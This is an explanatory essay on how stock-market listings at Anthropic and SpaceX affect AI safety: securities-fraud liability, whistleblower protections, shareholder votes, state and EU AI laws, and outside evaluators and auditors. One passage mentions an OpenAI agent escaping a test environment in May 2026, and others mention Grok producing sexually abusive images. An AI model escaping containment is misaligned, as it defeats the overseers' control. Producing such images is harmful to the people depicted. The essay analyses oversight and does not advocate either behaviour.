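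Anthropic may now become less willing to admit specific lapses. It warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). That gives its lawyers a reason to remove details from draft risk reports. Anthropic's next risk report will be its first as a listed company, and readers can check whether it admits specific lapses as openly as its August report did.

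Chakravorti's main complaint was that the filing discusses harm to other people only as a risk to Anthropic. He keeps a register of 103 AI risks and found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills. He proposed that Anthropic publish a second document on the harm its products could do to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so even before it listed it had to report periodically on how it has served the people it affects, and it still must. Chakravorti found that its disclosures described effort more than results.

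### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

SpaceX listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes among its risk factors and warned that they "may be more irreverent and harsher than our standard offerings" (PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*). The company said the modes could cause trouble with regulators and damage its reputation, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. It also told investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images, The Jerusalem Post reported.

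The most informative item was probably the more than $500 million that SpaceX had set aside for possible litigation losses, partly because of complaints about Grok's images, as Zeff and Dave (2026) report in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. A private xAI would not have had to publish that estimate. But it is less than 1% of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in its IPO, and the filing still described both modes as current features of Grok.

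Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from SOC Investment Group pointing out that the filing left out Musk's statement in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures. The group asked whether xAI's assets were still worth what SpaceX had paid. People worried about safety would also want to know whether the departing staff had worked on it, which an answer about asset values may not reveal.

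### Why a warning can protect the company

An investor who sues over a false or incomplete statement has to show that it misled buyers. Someone who bought SpaceX shares after reading that Grok might produce harmful images can hardly claim to be surprised by them. American judges have long dismissed suits over optimistic forecasts that came with clear, specific warnings. In 1995 Congress wrote a similar protection into law, which covers forecasts in a listed company's reports and earnings calls but not those made in an IPO.

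In lawsuits over disclosure, judges assess whether a company warned adequately about a danger, regardless of whether it did anything to address it. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by describing a hazard in detail, without changing its tests or safeguards.

The protection weakens if the company describes a problem as possible when it has already happened. Alphabet learned in early 2018 that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data to outside developers for about three years. It fixed the flaw but told nobody, and its next two quarterly reports said its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and Alphabet's shares fell. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue over the two reports, and in 2024 Alphabet agreed to pay $350 million to settle the case.

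The same reasoning could apply to a listed AI company. If its managers knew that an agent had escaped from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in May 2026, and the company then told shareholders that its agents "could" escape, the warning itself might support a legal claim. That risk would give the company a reason to disclose a serious incident within months, even one that harmed no customer. The rule doesn't cover incidents too small to matter to investors, which at a company worth $2 trillion could include quite dangerous ones.

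### When a false safety claim leads to liability

People who bought shares in an IPO can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if the prospectus misstated an important fact or left out one that it needed to include. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has few defenses, but its directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated the claims with reasonable care. This gives outsiders with a lot of money at stake a reason to question a company's safety claims before it lists, but this check happens only once.

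Section 11 measures damages from the offer price, which was $83 for Anthropic. Suppose the shares stood at $120 when news came out that a safety claim in the prospectus was false. If they fell to $90, a buyer who had paid $120 would recover nothing, because the shares would still be worth more than the offer price. If they fell to $70, the buyer could claim up to $13 a share. The rise in the share price since the IPO has therefore made these suits less of a threat.

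Buyers must also trace their shares to the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case against the software company Slack. Because Anthropic's insiders could also sell from the first day, someone who bought on the exchange may not be able to prove that their shares came from the IPO.

Investors who sue over false statements made after an IPO mostly rely on Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general ban on fraud. They have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that the price fell when the truth came out. The rule applies to private companies too, but a listing exposes a company to large group suits, because since 1988 the Supreme Court has let investors in a busy market sue together without each proving that they read the false statement.

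The Supreme Court held in 2024 that Rule 10b-5 prohibits lies and half-truths but not silence. An AI company that skips a test and never mentions it commits no fraud under the rule. But if the company states in its system card that testers examined the final version of a model when they had seen only an early one, it may have misled investors as well as customers. Managers can avoid that risk by running the test or by publishing a vaguer system card, and the vaguer card costs less. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary is probably too vague for anyone to prove false.

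One such case involved Boeing. In November 2018, after the first 737 MAX crash, the company told the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, an internal review had already concluded that the flight-control software posed a continuing safety problem. In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million, with the money going to investors. Neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

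Like the directors' settlement, the $200 million penalty was tiny compared with the cost of the crisis, so it gave the company little extra reason to build a safe aircraft. The SEC also penalized Boeing for what it said after a crash. If Boeing's managers had said nothing about safety that month, the SEC would have had a much weaker case, though the aircraft would have been just as dangerous.

### Which warnings the law protects

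Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has barred listed companies from punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be fraud against shareholders, certain other kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that dismissed employees have to show that their report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer wanted revenge. The employer then has to show that it would have dismissed them anyway.

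Whether this helps a safety tester depends on what the company has told investors. Managers who refuse her two more months of testing have made a dangerous decision, but not necessarily an illegal one. If the company had told shareholders that it never releases a model before its testers are satisfied, she could reasonably report the release as fraud. A company that makes detailed safety promises therefore unintentionally protects its employees better than one that promises nothing.

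The former xAI engineer who alleges he was fired for raising concerns about Grok lost his job before SpaceX listed, so this protection probably didn't cover him. It would cover a colleague who made a similar report today, if the report was about deceiving investors and not just about harmful images.

The SEC also rewards people who report violations. Someone whose tip leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of them, and can stay anonymous by working through a lawyer. For a penalty the size of Boeing's, the reward would be $20 million to $60 million. This may be a weaker incentive for Anthropic employees than for most people, because they hold an average of $43.9 million in equity, and a successful tip could reduce its value.

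Companies also have internal reporting systems. Anthropic gives staff an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its safety framework. Such a channel can alert managers to a problem they didn't know about, but it is less useful when they already know and want to release the model anyway.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, partly fills the gap for hazards that break no law. It protects employees who report that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about reports every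 quarter. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing such dangers, so an engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on older laws. It applies equally at OpenAI and Anthropic and doesn't depend on a stock market listing, so safety testers at private companies now have protection when they report the worst AI risks.

### Voting on AI safety

Shareholders of several large technology companies have voted on proposals about AI. Most were requests for reports on misinformation or on how the board oversees AI, not for longer tests of dangerous models.

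| Company and date | What the proposal asked for | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee on AI | 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on misinformation from generative AI | 18% |

The totals for Meta and Alphabet understate support among ordinary shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of Meta's votes. If he voted against the proposal and all other shareholders voted, the 17% in favor was about 44% of the votes he didn't control. Alphabet's founders hold slightly more than half of its votes, so by the same calculation about 37% of the other votes were in favor. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder, and support among their investors was lower.

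Even a majority wouldn't have bound the companies, because such proposals are nearly always advisory. Companies sometimes act on a losing proposal because managers dislike public disagreement with large investors, but founders with guaranteed control have less reason to do so. At Anthropic, a proposal the founders opposed could get at most 49.9% of the vote. Musk has the same kind of control at SpaceX.

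Founder control also makes both companies "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, so they don't need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. SpaceX said in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it intended to use such exemptions. People who expect a listing to improve governance often have these independence requirements in mind.

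The SEC has made it harder for shareholders to bring proposals. In February 2025 its staff withdrew guidance that had helped proposals on broad social issues reach a vote. That November the staff stopped reviewing most company requests to leave proposals out during the proxy season that ran to September 2026, so companies could largely decide for themselves which proposals to exclude, at the risk of being sued. The SEC also warned large funds in 2025 that they could face heavier reporting duties if they pressed company managers too hard, and BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the change.

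Under thresholds the SEC adopted in 2020, a shareholder must have held $25,000 of stock for one year, or a smaller amount for longer, to submit a shareholder proposal. People who bought Anthropic's shares in the IPO can't meet the one-year minimum until November 2027. A 2025 Texas law lets some companies raise the requirement to $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares. SpaceX, a Texas company that applied to list on Nasdaq's Texas exchange, appears to qualify.

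The more ambitious hope for shareholders rests on funds that own nearly every listed company, since they bear some of the harm that one company does to the others. In the earlier example, an accident cost Anthropic $50 billion in lost business and did $500 billion of harm to others. If $200 billion of that harm fell on other listed companies, and Anthropic compensated all its victims for a tenth of their losses, listed companies, including Anthropic, would lose $280 billion in total.

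A delay that made the accident one percentage point less likely would reduce the companies' combined expected losses by $2.8 billion and cost $1.7 billion. A fund that owned 5% of every company would gain $140 million and lose $85 million, so it should want the delay. A shareholder who owned only Anthropic should not, because Anthropic's own expected loss would fall by $1 billion, which is less than the delay would cost.

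Fund managers have been slow to act on this reasoning. They compete largely on low fees, and any fund that spent money on AI experts would share the benefit with every rival fund. The reasoning also leaves out harm to people who own no shares. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit by a Meta shareholder who argued that the company's directors should have considered the damage it did to the rest of his portfolio. The judge held that directors of an ordinary corporation should pursue that corporation's own value. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to consider such damage, but funds can't force them to.

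### Rules that bind private companies too

Several laws and promises apply whether or not a company is publicly traded. If one of them required a minimum amount of testing, managers could tell impatient investors that the company had to do it.

| Check | Does it set a minimum of testing? | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No; a company must follow its own published framework | California's attorney general | In force since January 2026 |
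| New York's RAISE Act | No; much like California's law | New York's attorney general | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act | In part; testing must be state of the art | The European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Anthropic's access for evaluators | No | Nobody directly | Promised in September 2026 |
| White House accord | No | Nobody | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

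SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This rule gives the public some of the protection that securities law gives investors, and it covers private companies such as OpenAI.

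SB 53 makes cuts to a company's safety framework visible but does little to prevent them. The company still writes the framework itself. If investors pressed it to shorten its tests, it could change the framework, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days, and still comply with the law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

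New York came closer to setting a limit when its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Companies will have to report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's financial regulator, and can face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' laws may also face federal lawsuits, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

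The European Union's AI Act has the strongest requirement. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce society-wide risks. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue. Goldman Sachs forecasts revenue of roughly $52 billion for Anthropic in 2026, and the maximum fine on that amount would be about $1.6 billion, close to the assumed cost of a two-month delay.

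A company that skipped an established test to meet a quarterly forecast could therefore break European law. But the act doesn't say how many weeks of testing are enough, and regulators will judge the state of the art partly by what leading developers do. If those developers all shortened their tests, the standard could fall. A company could also release a model in the United States before Europe, which would protect Europeans from some failures but not from cyberattacks by American users of the model.

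### Evaluators and auditors

Amodei's promise to give outside evaluators permanent access goes further than any of these laws in one respect, because evaluators inside the company could see right away if it dropped a test. Mowshowitz read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would carry out the rest of Amodei's plan only if the whole industry joined. Gadinis wrote in late October that the company was still working to develop an evaluator.

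Evaluators can report a rushed release but have no power to stop it, and Anthropic could end their access. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has a section on external review, calls itself a voluntary framework. The listing may make the promise of external review somewhat harder to break, because a company that quietly restricted what evaluators could see and then told investors it had evaluators in place could face the fraud claims described above.

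Six companies made similar promises in the White House accord of 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, whose parent SpaceX now takes part (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On 3 December they each agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

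The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) adds that the "critical areas" the controls must monitor are not yet fully defined. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who had not yet examined any models. The accord may become binding, since Washington was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

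Who chooses and pays the auditors may matter as much as the deadline. The Indian state of Gujarat required factories to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particles in smoke, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that broke the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

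An AI model is much harder to measure than smoke, so even honest auditors could miss its worst faults. The companies in the accord will also hire their own auditors, as the factories did, and an auditor who reports that a model needs two more months of testing may worry about not being hired again. The White House could reduce that worry by assigning auditors from an approved list and having the companies pay for them through a common fund.
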